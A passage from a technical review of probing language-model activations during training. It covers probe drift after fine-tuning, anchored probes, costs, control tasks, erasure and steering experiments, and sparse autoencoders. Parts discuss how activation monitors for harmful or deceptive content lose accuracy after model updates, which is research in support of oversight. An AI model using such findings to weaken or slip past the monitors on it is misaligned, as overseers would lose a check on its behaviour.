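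The share of a frozen probe's decline that comes from such movement varies between studies. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for harmful requests, private data and two other properties on two finished chat models, then changed the models. After fine-tuning, 43 to 54 per cent of the probes had lost at least 0.05 of AUROC, depending on the fine-tuning method. After quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely, at most about 3 per cent had lost that much. Refitting the probe, which Duan did in 42 cases, recovered a median of 98 per cent of the loss, so nearly all the information was still there.

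Ravulapalli and Chadha got a less clear result in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model during reinforcement learning on code. A frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a refitted probe's fell from 0.864 to 0.792, so about half of the decline remained after refitting. That remaining decline is uncertain, because they found no trend in the refitted probe in another measurement on the same run.

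Researchers can repair a frozen probe without new labels. They run the same unlabelled texts through the old and new checkpoints, fit a map from the new activations to the old ones, and apply the probe to the mapped activations. In Duan's larger repair test, this was enough in all 111 cases that needed it, while maps fitted to randomly shuffled pairs made performance worse. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps of further training, and that an affine map restored them in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the loss, and the rest also required stretching or shearing.

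All these experiments start from a network that already represents the property. Between step 0 and step 10,000 of pretraining, the earlier activations may contain nothing for a map to align with. A full map for a layer of width 1,024 also has over a million parameters, a thousand times as many as the probe it repairs.

A probe can still work after a representation changes. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful prompts still worked after distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model's outputs. This fits the calculation above, where a rotation of 30° has almost no effect on a probe.

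Sometimes a frozen probe loses accuracy only because its threshold is out of date. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes frozen probes that read which digits are present in parts of a number grid as a model fills it in. Their accuracy dropped as the grid filled up, because nearly every digit was present nearly everywhere and the old threshold no longer suited the data. Their AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, stayed at 1.0. This happened within single solutions, not between checkpoints, but a fixed threshold can fail in the same way during training.

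Updated probes suit a live run, because they don't require anyone to stop and fit thousands of classifiers. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), which also uses the probe scores to train the model, each probe takes a set number of training steps after every update to the model. *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* (2026) gives a fuller recipe for monitoring. Each probe has its own optimiser, and a stop-gradient operation prevents the probe's errors from changing the network. At regular intervals, the probes train on one half of a batch and the program tests them on the other half. It then smooths the readings with a moving average:

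new average = β × new reading + (1 − β) × old average

Smoothing removes noise but delays the signal. If β is 0.1 and the true accuracy suddenly jumps, the average needs 22 readings to show 90 per cent of the jump. *Hypernym Bias* (2025), a study of image classifiers, notes that probes trained alongside the network can use its entire training set but have to adapt to its changing weights. If such a probe starts with random weights, it will improve even if the network doesn't, so researchers should train it fully on the randomly initialised network before they start the run.

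The best way to track a structure is probably to refit probes at every checkpoint while keeping some frozen. If a frozen probe's performance falls while the refitted probe's holds steady, the representation has moved. If both fall, the property has become harder to read.

Researchers can also compare the probes' predictions instead of their weights. Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, trained image classifiers for up to 4,000 passes through the data and measured how often probes from different times in training assigned the same class to the same image. They also used centred kernel alignment, which compares how similar the inputs' representations are to one another at the two times and is unaffected by rotation. In a vision transformer, the representations at nearly all depths changed together, while in a convolutional network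 they changed at different times.

### Probe size and random seeds

A linear probe may miss a property that a slightly larger probe can read. Lee and Kondor show that a small family of probes that is unaffected by affine changes of coordinates must consist of polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are degree 1. A full degree-2 probe, which also uses products of pairs of activations, needs 525,825 coefficients at width 1,024, but a restricted version that multiplies two weighted sums and adds a third needs about 3,000. On a task that required comparing two tokens, the restricted version raised AUROC by 0.17 to 0.20 in Pythia models of several sizes. But like any more flexible classifier, it may be doing the comparison itself.

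Larger probes also vary more between random seeds. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe with 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation error. Compared with a typical seed, this reduced the test error by 0.003 in the median case and 0.008 on average. Choosing a better type of probe reduced it from 0.064 to 0.025. They recommend putting more effort into designing the probe than into searching for a good seed, though they still advise trying several seeds.

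For a curve over training, the median over several seeds is safer than the best seed, since a checkpoint may look better only because one of its probes had a lucky seed. The spread between seeds shows how large a change must be to merit attention. Picking the best seed makes sense when the goal is one good detector. Linear probes have less need for multiple seeds, because with some regularisation their fitting problem has a single solution. Their results still vary with the sample of texts, so Duan trained every linear probe on five random subsamples.

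### Anchor-relative probes

If coordinates turn during training, a probe could use measurements that don't depend on them. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, replace each activation with its angles to a fixed set of examples, called anchors:

r(x) = [angle(h(x), h(a₁)), ..., angle(h(x), h(aₖ))]

Here h(x) is the activation for the text x, and a₁ to aₖ are the anchor texts. Rotating all the activations together doesn't change the angles between them, so a probe trained on the angles still works. The list also has the same length for models of any width. In the main version of the method, h(x) concatenates the activations from all layers into one vector, so nobody has to match the layers of one model to those of another.

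Bakker and Louizos tested the method with 300 or 600 anchors on finished models from several developers. They trained a probe on one model and applied it unchanged to another, so they needed no labels from the new model. The transferred probe detected unsafe answers with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset and 0.84 on the other, compared with 0.95 and 0.88 for anchored probes trained on the target model itself. Ordinary probes did no better than chance when moved between two models of the same width and depth. Anchored probes also degraded less than ordinary ones when the researchers fine-tuned two Qwen models.

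A probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters worked almost perfectly on one with 70 billion, but a probe trained on the larger model performed close to chance on the smaller one. In general, probes transferred worse to models that were bad at the task. Early checkpoints are weak models too, so a probe trained on a late checkpoint may well fail on an early one. Bakker and Louizos did not test pretraining checkpoints.

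Using angles also corrects only for rotation and uniform scaling, which Dingeto's results suggest are about half of the problem. Alpman (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, reports a failed test of a different anchor-based method and finds that closer alignment between two models did not mean better transfer. For now, anchored probes look like a useful addition to refitted ones, but not a replacement.

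### What it costs

For example, researchers could probe all 24 layers of Pythia-410M at each of its 154 checkpoints, using 5,000 texts, each 128 tokens long and labelled for 200 properties. They would store activations at one position per text, using two bytes per number.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | 24 × 154 × 200 | 739,200 |
| Activations per checkpoint | 5,000 × 24 × 1,024 × 2 bytes | 246 MB |
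| Activations for the whole run | 246 MB × 154 | 38 GB |
| Tokens read | 5,000 × 128 × 154 | 98.6 million |
| Labels | 5,000 × 200 | 1 million |

Running a token through a network takes about 2 operations per weight, and training on it takes about 6, since the gradients cost roughly twice as much as the prediction. With Pythia's 300 billion training tokens, the share of training compute is

(98.6 million × 2) / (300 billion × 6) = 0.011 per cent

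The number of weights cancels out, so the share is the same for a larger model trained on the same amount of text. Even with 1,000 passes through 4,000 training texts, fitting all 739,200 linear probes adds only about 15 per cent to the compute used by the forward passes. Trying 100 seeds for each probe would make fitting take far more compute than the forward passes, as would storing all 128 positions, which takes 4.8 terabytes.

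Transferring files can take longer than the computation. The 154 checkpoints total roughly 126 GB, and Ravulapalli and Chadha report that downloading weights took most of their running time.

Human work takes much more time. At ten seconds per label, a million labels take almost 2,800 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work. A language model could do most of the labelling, but people would still have to define each property and check a sample. They would also have to produce texts for properties such as deception, because ordinary text contains few clear examples.

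Someone then has to interpret the results, and more computing power alone doesn't speed this up. There are 4,800 curves, one for each property in each layer, and looking at each for one minute takes 80 hours. Some will rise by chance. For each rise that seems real, researchers have to find out what the probe is detecting, usually by writing new texts that separate the property from everything that tends to occur with it.

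### Two working systems

TRACE (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) is a toolkit that builds this procedure into the training loop. It attaches hooks, small pieces of code that copy activations and gradients at set intervals without interfering with the network. Besides running probes, it measures how many dimensions the activations effectively use and how sharply the loss curves around the current weights, and it sorts prediction errors by type.

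The toolkit avoids manual labelling by using artificial text. A companion program generates sentences such as "noun139 transitive_verb8s noun40 preposition4 location2" and records the role of every word. However, success on such sentences doesn't show that the same probes would work on natural language.

In a small test, Aljaafari and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers and a width of 96 on 50,000 sentences for 70,000 steps. Probe confidence settled early for the central roles, such as the agent and the action, but fluctuated for longer for locations and destinations. Some dips in confidence coincided with changes in the number of dimensions and in the curvature, which the researchers take as evidence that the measures detect the same shifts in learning.

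The dips could also come from the representation rotating. The sample code loads probes from saved files, so the probes are frozen, and a frozen probe loses confidence when the representation rotates. Refitting the probes at those steps would show which explanation is right. The demonstration shows that the toolkit runs and produces readable curves, but not that the curves identify real changes in the information the network encodes.

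Developers want to know during training how well a model does on mathematics, coding and other tests, but having it write out all the answers is slow. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) instead trained a probe that reads the model's activations for a question and predicts the chance that the model would answer correctly. To get labels, they had the model at one checkpoint answer almost 30,000 questions from six benchmarks, eight times each, and recorded the fraction of correct answers for each question.

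Their best design, which they call a submodel probe, is a small separate transformer. Each of its layers takes activations from the corresponding layer of the large model. At one pretraining checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B, it did much better than the alternatives.

| Predictor | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model's loss on the text | 0.580 |
| Linear probe | 0.581 |
| Probe made by adding small trainable matrices to the model | 0.676 |
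| Submodel probe | 0.789 |

A submodel probe trained at step 200,000 scored 0.764 on that checkpoint and 0.751 on the last one. On another model, Apertus 8B, the score of a probe trained at step 400,000 fell from 0.781 to 0.743 by the end of pretraining. Once trained, the probe cut the time for an evaluation of Olmo from 0.78 hours to 0.05 hours. For models that write out long reasoning, it reduced the time more than 200-fold.

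Liu and colleagues conclude that the relation between activations and success changes little during training. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that the probe mostly learned which questions are hard. Hard questions tend to stay hard, so such a probe would transfer well between checkpoints without detecting much about the network's current state.

Their damage test gives this account some support. They added random noise to the weights of the step-800,000 checkpoint and compared the real scores with the predictions.

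| Noise | Real average score | Predicted average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.498 | 0.516 |
| 0.1 | 0.459 | 0.504 |
| 0.2 | 0.292 | 0.456 |

The probe's predictions were in the right order, but it predicted a drop of only 0.060 when the heavier damage lowered the model's performance by 0.205. The AUROC stayed above 0.75 because the probe could still rank the questions. Liu and colleagues regard the probe as a low-compute warning of substantial decline, which is fair if developers follow up a small predicted drop with a full evaluation. The probe combines every layer into a single prediction, so it wouldn't show which structure had changed.

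## When a concept becomes readable and when the model uses it

Studies with labelled probes mostly agree that grammar becomes readable early in a language model's training, while facts and common sense take longer. It is less clear what a good probe score means, because a probe can score well on an untrained network and can read a property that the network doesn't use.

### Grammar first, facts later

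Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*, retrained RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter model that learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. They saved about 62 checkpoints over a million steps, spaced more closely at the start, and ran five collections of tests on each. For one collection, they trained linear probes to label parts of speech and other grammatical properties. The other four used the model's own predictions, for instance whether it gave "Aaron broke the unicycle" a higher score than "Aaron broken the unicycle".

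| Knowledge | Test | Share of training needed to reach 97% of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Trained linear probes | 20% |
| Grammar | Model's own sentence scores | 36% |
| Facts and common sense | Model's own predictions | More than half, in most tests |
| Reasoning | Model's own predictions | Mostly not learned |

The model also learned grammar faster than facts when the researchers tested it without training a probe, so the type of test isn't the only cause of the difference. The order was the same for models trained only on Wikipedia, only on news or only on stories. Some reasoning scores didn't rise steadily. On a test of whether something is always or never true, the model did best at initialisation, and on a test of negation it improved, got worse and improved again. RoBERTa is a small, old model, so its failure to learn reasoning is weak evidence about current models.

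Many probe scores for linguistic tasks rise too early for the usual checkpoints to capture. *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) studied five BERT training runs of 2 million steps, each with a different random seed. Many scores had already levelled off by step 20,000, the first public checkpoint after initialisation. The researchers therefore repeated the early part of training, saved 29 more checkpoints per seed, and fitted probes for nine tasks to all 290 checkpoints.

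Scores rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, within the first 0.5 per cent of training. By then, scores for parts of speech and the topic of a text were within 10 per cent of their final values. Scores for grammatical links between words, and for links between words that refer to the same thing, levelled off at around step 100,000. Scores for named entities kept rising after that, and those for sentiment and logical inference rose a second time, by a smaller amount. The late gains were largest for open-ended categories such as nouns, people and organisations, which fits a model that has learned grammar and is still learning about the world. Question answering stayed near chance, though this may only mean that a linear probe can't do the task.

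Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also measured how far each probe's weights turned between checkpoints, where 0° means no change and 90° means the old and new weights have nothing in common. The weights turned by about 45° per checkpoint during the steep phase, and still turned by 5 to 20° at the end of training, even for tasks whose scores had stopped changing. Between runs with different seeds, the angle was always above 80°, although the information was most readable at similar depths. A representation can therefore keep changing while the scores of refitted probes stay flat, and a probe from one run would probably do badly on another.

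In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied the method to properties closer to AI safety. They took 360 pretraining checkpoints of Amber, an open 7-billion-parameter model, and fitted a linear probe for each property at each of the 32 layers in every checkpoint, for a total of 11,520 probes per property.

| Property | What the probe had to distinguish |
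|---|---|
| Reliability | True and false answers to questions that invite common misconceptions |
| Toxicity | Toxic and harmless statements about minority groups |
| Privacy | Texts that respect privacy and texts that don't |
| Fairness | Stereotyped and fair statements |
| Robustness | Normal sentences and sentences with 5% of the letters in the wrong case |

For all five properties, probe accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated, and was highest in the middle layers. Qian and colleagues conclude that models can distinguish these concepts early. A model can do this without being trustworthy. The robustness probe only has to detect odd capital letters, and a model may need to recognise toxic text to predict it well.

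### How a probe can score well on a random network

Suppose researchers probe an untrained network for parts of speech. Its weights are random but the same for every input, so each word still gets its own recognisable vector. If the probe's training texts contain 500 different words and the layer is 1,024 wide, a linear probe can learn any list of tags for those words. Suppose also that 95 per cent of the words in the test texts occur in the training texts, and that these have their usual tag 94 per cent of the time. The probe has to guess the tags of the remaining 5 per cent and gets 20 per cent of those right.

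accuracy = 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.903

The probe is right 90 per cent of the time because it has memorised the label for each word in a small vocabulary. The network contributes only a different vector for each word.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. They give every word a random tag and keep the tag fixed wherever the word occurs. These tags have no meaning, so a probe can learn them only by memorising. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. In the example, the control accuracy is

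0.95 × 1.00 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.960

because a word's random tag never varies. Selectivity is therefore 0.903 − 0.960 = −0.057, which shows that the 90 per cent is no evidence of grammar in the network.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, an older trained language model. The nonlinear probes in this table have one hidden layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
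| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the meaningless one. Probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but a linear probe was more selective on the second, probably because individual words are easier to identify in the first.

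Control tasks also have weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task. The control therefore rewards pure memorising and is unlike any natural language task. It also tests for only one shortcut, recognising the word.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes controls for a different shortcut. Its probes predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Transplants succeed more often when the activation comes from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. In one control, the experimenters shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average AUROC of 0.28 in one model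 and 0.26 in another. A probe for deceptive answers needs a similar control. If most deceptive examples are about money, for instance, researchers should shuffle labels among texts on the same topic.

The simplest baseline for a study of training is the same probe fitted at step 0. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found F1 scores above 60 per cent there for parts of speech and for links between words that refer to the same thing. F1 combines how many cases a probe finds with how often it is right. In a pilot study, Liu and colleagues found that nonlinear probes scored close to the maximum even on randomly initialised RoBERTa, so they used linear ones. This baseline is not enough by itself, because words may become easier or harder to memorise as training changes their vectors. Running the control task at every checkpoint would show whether this happens.

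### Counting bits

Accuracy leaves out how hard the probe had to work. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this by treating the probe as a way to compress labels. Imagine that two people have the same activations but only one has the labels. That person could send them with the help of a probe, at a cost of

codelength = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | aᵢ) + bits needed to describe the probe

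where p(yᵢ | aᵢ) is the probability that the probe gives to the right label for activation aᵢ. A label with probability 0.9 costs 0.15 bits, and one with probability 0.5 costs 1 bit. If the property follows a simple pattern in the activations, a simple probe predicts it well and both terms are small. If the probe has to memorise, describing it takes many bits.

In another version, called the online code, the sender transmits the labels in blocks, and both people refit the same probe after each block, so the sender never has to describe the probe. If the pattern is clear, the probe predicts well after only a few examples, and the later blocks take fewer bits to send. This version needs only an ordinary probe, but researchers have to fit it about ten times per checkpoint.

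Voita and Titov compared the trained ELMo with a version whose upper layers had random weights, using about 2 million words with 48 possible tags. These are the results for the first layer above the word vectors.

| Measure | Trained | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.8% | 95.7% |
| Codelength, including the probe | 209 kilobits | 273 kilobits |
| Online codelength | 192 kilobits | 294 kilobits |

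The random network's accuracy is almost the same as the trained network's, but its online code is 53 per cent longer. Part of this contrast comes from reporting accuracy instead of error, which nearly doubles, from 2.2 to 4.3 per cent. The random network also kept ELMo's trained word vectors, so it is not equivalent to a network at step 0, before any training.

Codelength's stronger advantage is its stability. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on the word vectors alone. Accuracy failed to favour the real tags over the random ones in eight of them, while codelength favoured the real tags in all ten. Codelength isn't infallible, though. When they probed the second layer for words that refer to the same thing, the code that includes the probe was slightly shorter for the random network than for the trained one (54.3 against 56.8 kilobits), while the online code was shorter for the trained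 one.

Codelength can also reveal changes that accuracy misses. In the BERT runs, the codelength for parts of speech kept falling after the score levelled off around step 10,000, so they were still becoming easier to read from the representation.

### Erasing a property

None of these measures shows whether the network uses the property. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) test this by erasing the property from the network's activations. They fit a linear probe, remove the directions it uses, and repeat with a new probe on what remains until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. They then run the rest of the network on the altered activations. If its predictions get worse, it may have been using the property.

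Removing many directions would damage any network, so they also remove the same number of random directions for comparison. The table gives their results for the last layer of BERT, which predicted about 94 per cent of words correctly before the removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right after erasure | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical links | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
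| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad parts of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Parts of speech clearly matter for word prediction. Erasing the detailed tags reduces accuracy to 12 per cent, compared with 56 per cent when dimensions are removed at random. The evidence for grammatical links is weaker because erasing them removes 738 of BERT's 768 activation dimensions, and removing that many at random is almost as destructive. Phrase boundaries are easy to read from the activations, but erasing them does not harm word prediction.

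Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.085) between probe accuracy and the damage from erasure, though six properties give only a rough estimate. They repeated the test with the target word hidden from the model, as in BERT's training. Erasing information about where phrases end then lowered word-prediction accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent, while random removal lowered it only to 57.3. So whether a network uses a property can depend on the task.

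Erasure may exaggerate a property's importance by removing other properties that tend to occur with it. It can also understate that importance, because it leaves any nonlinear trace in place and can't detect that an earlier layer has already used the property. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model had already used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer.

### Lagged coupling

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, measured both reading and use across training. The study covers six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 143,000. It uses four families of tasks:

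- Template contrast, which tests the basic difference between answer formats.
- Distractor robustness, which adds misleading cues.
- Prior-bias override, where the right answer conflicts with one the model already favours.
- Negative transfer, where related but wrong patterns interfere.

For each of the 192 combinations of model, checkpoint and task family, Xun made three measurements. The first was the AUROC of a linear probe on the residual stream. Another AUROC measured how well the model's own output separated the two classes, using the score of the designated answer minus the score of its strongest rival. To measure causal effect, Xun added a vector of length 1 along the probe's direction to the activation and recorded how much this answer score changed. Random vectors of the same length, added at the same place, provided the comparison:

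z = (effect of the probe direction − average effect of random directions) / standard deviation of the random effects

A z value between −2 and 2 counts as indistinguishable from a random edit. Xun combined the task families into one z value for each model and checkpoint, giving 48 in total.

The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every model from step 1,000 onwards. The models' own answers improved much more slowly, and steering along the probe direction did almost nothing. Two of the models show the pattern:

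| Step | 2.8B, output AUROC | 2.8B, z | 12B, output AUROC | 12B, z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.534 | −2.68 | 0.524 | −0.12 |
| 2,000 | 0.517 | −2.48 | 0.512 | −2.43 |
| 4,000 | 0.519 | 0.00 | 0.632 | 0.63 |
| 8,000 | 0.621 | −0.91 | 0.561 | 2.49 |
| 16,000 | 0.687 | 0.75 | 0.662 | −0.31 |
| 32,000 | 0.791 | 0.72 | 0.752 | 1.04 |
| 64,000 | 0.857 | 0.45 | 0.815 | −0.06 |
| 143,000 | 0.968 | −0.56 | 0.909 | −0.56 |

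In 43 of the 48 cells, z was within the range of random edits. The only clearly positive result came from the 12B model at step 8,000. Four cells, all in the first 2,000 steps, were clearly negative: pushing towards the right answer made that answer less likely. About two cells in 48 would fall outside the range by chance, so the single positive result means little. The four negative results are harder to dismiss, because chance would produce only about 0.3 such cells among the twelve from the first 2,000 steps.

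Early in some Pythia runs, the model does worse than chance at choosing between two names. teys7007's *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* has checkpoints every 50 steps through one such period, with the worst performance at step 2,850. These checkpoints could show whether the harmful edits fall in the same period.

Xun had fixed the analysis and two hypotheses before collecting the main data. The hypotheses were that the onset of control shifts with model size and that control develops in a consistent direction over training. The results for both were indeterminate. The estimated slope for model size was 0.24, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.60 to 0.87. Over training, three models showed a trend in the same direction and three showed no clear trend. Of the 191 cases with a defined measure of development, 66 (about 35 per cent) went backwards, compared with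 about half if the measure were pure noise.

Xun concludes that a concept becomes readable before the model uses it, and that the delay doesn't shrink in larger models. Readability came first in all 11 cases analysed for order, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the analysis included only cases whose milestones had occurred in the expected order. The probes were also already near-perfect at the first checkpoint, so no other milestone could have come earlier. The confidence interval allows for the delay either shrinking or growing with model size. Xun also reports that answers become informative later in larger models, but the 6.9B model passed an output AUROC of 0.75 at step 16,000, before the 2.8B model did.

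A repeat on two sizes of OLMo-2, another open model family, gave the same overall pattern with smaller effects. Xun had decided in advance to treat results from fewer than three sizes as weak support at most.

Before using any checkpoint, Xun computed a fingerprint of its weights and checked that no two steps had the same one. One public release of Pythia-2.8B failed this check because it had duplicate weights, which is also why Ravulapalli and Chadha left that model out. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* traces five generations of releases. The oldest files are sound, but in one later generation every checkpoint is a copy of the final one. Probing that release would make every property look fully readable from the start. Xun reports this kind of result, but used a verified release, so duplicate weights don't explain it. Other studies need the same check.

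### Early learning or an easy task?

An AUROC of 0.99 at step 1,000 could mean either that Pythia learns these distinctions very quickly or that the probe distinguishes the prompts by their wording, which it could do even if the model had learned nothing. The study starts at step 1,000, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

By step 1,000, Pythia has trained on about 2.1 billion tokens, which is enough for real learning. The steep phase in the BERT runs ended after about 133 million tokens, so if Pythia learns at a similar rate per token, its steep phase would end well before Xun's first checkpoint. However, Xun's tasks are controlled contrasts between answer formats, which may leave obvious traces in the prompt. Ravulapalli and Chadha probed for a harder property, which task belonged to which name, and their probe was not far above chance at their first checkpoint.

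The missing test is easy to run because Pythia's public checkpoints go back to step 0. If the probes already scored 0.99 at step 0, the result would reflect the prompts and the network's architecture. If they rose from 0.5 to 0.99 before step 1,000, the network would have learned the distinction. A control task fitted to these prompts would help show whether the probe relies on wording.

Until someone runs these tests, the study gives only limited support for using probes as sensors. A probe that scores 0.99 at its first reading and at every later one can't show when a structure formed. It also reads something that the prompt determines, which may differ from what the model is about to do.

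### What a failed edit can show

Xun also concludes that probes are poor tools for steering the model during most of training, but this result depends on how the model is edited. A probe finds the direction that best separates two classes, and later layers may use a different one.

Suppose a property raises a₁ by 3 on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and raises a₂ by 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the noise in the two is independent, the best linear probe weights each number by its shift divided by its variance:

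w = (3/9, 0.3/0.01) = (0.33, 30)

A step of length 1 in this direction changes a₂ by 1.00 and a₁ by only 0.01. If the next layer reads a₁, the step does almost nothing, even though the network uses the property. A step of the same length along the difference between the class averages, (3, 0.3), changes a₁ by 0.995.

The size of the edit also matters. In Pythia-12B, the typical component of the activation along the probe direction grew from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end, so the same edit went from about 26 times the typical component to less than half of it. Xun tried several strengths and found no response in the cells without an effect, which partly answers this objection. But the largest effect in the study was 0.016, which changes the odds of the right answer against its rival by less than 2 per cent, and the random edits also did very little. When no edit of this size has much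 effect, the comparison gives little evidence about whether the network uses the probe's direction.

The location of an edit can matter as much as its direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image models that count objects. In the middle layers, a probe could barely read the count from the parts of the image that contained objects, yet swapping in activations from another image at those parts changed the answer. In the last layers, a probe could read the count from the same parts with over 90 per cent accuracy, but swapping the activations had no effect because the model had already moved the information elsewhere. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe that was perfectly accurate at all 32 layers of a model, so its accuracy could not identify the layer where interventions had the most influence.

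Other researchers have found that some directions can steer a model early in training. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, studied OLMo-3 7B at 17 pretraining checkpoints. They had the model write texts in which a character was evil, sycophantic, impolite or humorous, and texts in which the character had the opposite trait. The difference between the average activations for the two sets of texts gave a direction for each trait. Adding this direction to the model's activations changed its writing after only 0.22 per cent of pretraining, and directions from early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model. The researchers used random and shuffled directions as controls. Steering towards evil reached its full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while steering towards humour barely worked even at the end of pretraining.

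The method can't detect a direction before the model writes well enough to express the trait, so steering may be possible even earlier. Directions can evidently steer the model long before they settle, since the early ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final form, or an angle of roughly 73°.

She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, found a much later point in training. They lightly fine-tuned checkpoints of CrystalCoder, another open model, and tried to steer their emotional tone. Steering towards anger began to work at about 68 per cent of training, well after the model could express anger when asked. Before 48 per cent, the direction they extracted for anger looked like noise. In this study, anger became easier to read at about the time that steering began to work, as angry and neutral texts became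 easier to separate.

| Study | Direction | Size of the edit | When steering began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xun | Weights of a linear probe | Same length at every checkpoint | No lasting effect by the end |
| She and colleagues | Main axis of difference between paired texts | Same multiplier at every checkpoint | About 68% for anger |
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | Difference between average activations | Same share of the activation's length | 0.22% for the earliest traits |

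Only Moskvoretskii and colleagues scaled their edits to the size of the activations, which changes greatly during pretraining. The models, properties and measures of success also differ, so scaling may not explain the disagreement. Repeating Xun's experiment using scaled edits and differences between averages would show how much of the delay depends on the method.

Qian and colleagues give another reason to doubt a general delay. They took a direction from Amber's halfway checkpoint and added it to the finished chat model, which raised the share of truthful answers on their test from 39 to 73 per cent. A direction from the chat model raised it to 70 per cent. Both edits slightly lowered scores on some tests of general ability. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) also reports successful steering in OLMo-2, the family that Xun used for the repeat. Its directions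 for moral concepts worked for both probing and steering, but the experimenters had not yet compared them with random directions.

How well a concept separates in the activations helps predict whether steering will work. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports this link across several model families. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes a measure that applies the model's own output matrix to the activation instead of a separately trained probe. Across 24 sets of concepts, this measure correlated with steering success at between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. These are correlations in finished models, but the measure needs little enough computation to run at every checkpoint. Anyone who hopes to act on a probe's reading could record this measure alongside the AUROC, and erase the property at a few checkpoints to see whether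 the model's behaviour changes.

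## Finding structures that nobody has labelled

Every probe described so far starts from a labelled property, so none of them will reveal a structure that nobody thought of. Other methods split activations into features without using labels, and researchers then work out what each feature responds to.

### Dictionaries of features

The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It turns an activation x into a long list of feature values f, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

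f = ReLU(E·x + b)

x̂ = D·f + c

E is the encoder matrix, D is the decoder matrix, and b and c are lists of constants. Each row of E works much like a linear probe, but with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, in place of the sigmoid. Column i of D, written dᵢ, is the direction that feature i adds to the rebuilt activation x̂. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ fᵢ·‖dᵢ‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length, or norm, of a vector. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises heavy use of features, and λ sets the balance between the two. Without the second term, the SAE could rebuild every activation from thousands of features at once, and none of them would need to mean anything. The norm ‖dᵢ‖ closes a loophole, since the SAE could otherwise make all its feature values tiny and its directions very long.

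Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1.2, 1.6). The SAE can rebuild it exactly with the first two features, at values 1.2 and 1.6, for a penalty of 2.8λ. It can also rebuild it with the third feature alone, at value 2, for a penalty of 2λ. The second solution has the lower penalty, so a combination that occurs often tends to get a feature of its own. A top-k SAE has no penalty and instead keeps the k largest feature values for each activation.

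To find out what a feature means, researchers read the texts on which its value is highest, or have a language model read them and suggest a label. Researchers who use an SAE therefore have to interpret many features instead of labelling texts. One dictionary discussed below has 98,304 features for a layer only 768 numbers wide. An SAE can also miss things, because the dictionary has no feature for whatever the SAE fails to rebuild.

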